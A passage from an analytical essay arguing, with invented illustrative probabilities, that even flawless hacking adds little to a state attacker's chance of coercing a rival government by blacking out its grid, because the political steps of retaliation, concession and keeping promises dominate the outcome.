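If the government agrees, someone still has to take over the province, which normally means sending soldiers. The government could also break its promise once the power was back. A superhuman attacker could deter this better than Sandworm could, because it might be able to black out the country again whenever it liked. The government would try to remove that threat by rebuilding with fewer connections and more manual controls, at great expense.

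Perfect hacking might add little to an attacker's chance of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack requires four technical steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, and three political ones, each with a 50 per cent chance: the rival does not retaliate, gives in, and keeps its word. If all seven are independent, the attacker succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. Flawless hacking raises this only to 12.5 per cent.

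The best argument against such a calculation is that the steps are not independent. A government is more likely to give in when facing a year without electricity than a weekend. If greater damage raised the chance of concession from 50 to 90 per cent and left the other chances unchanged, flawless hacking would succeed 22.5 per cent of the time. But greater damage would probably also make retaliation more likely.

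The attacker could improve its odds more easily by asking for less. If it demanded only that the rival stop sending weapons to a distant ally, it would not need soldiers to seize territory, and the rival would have much less reason to risk a war by refusing.
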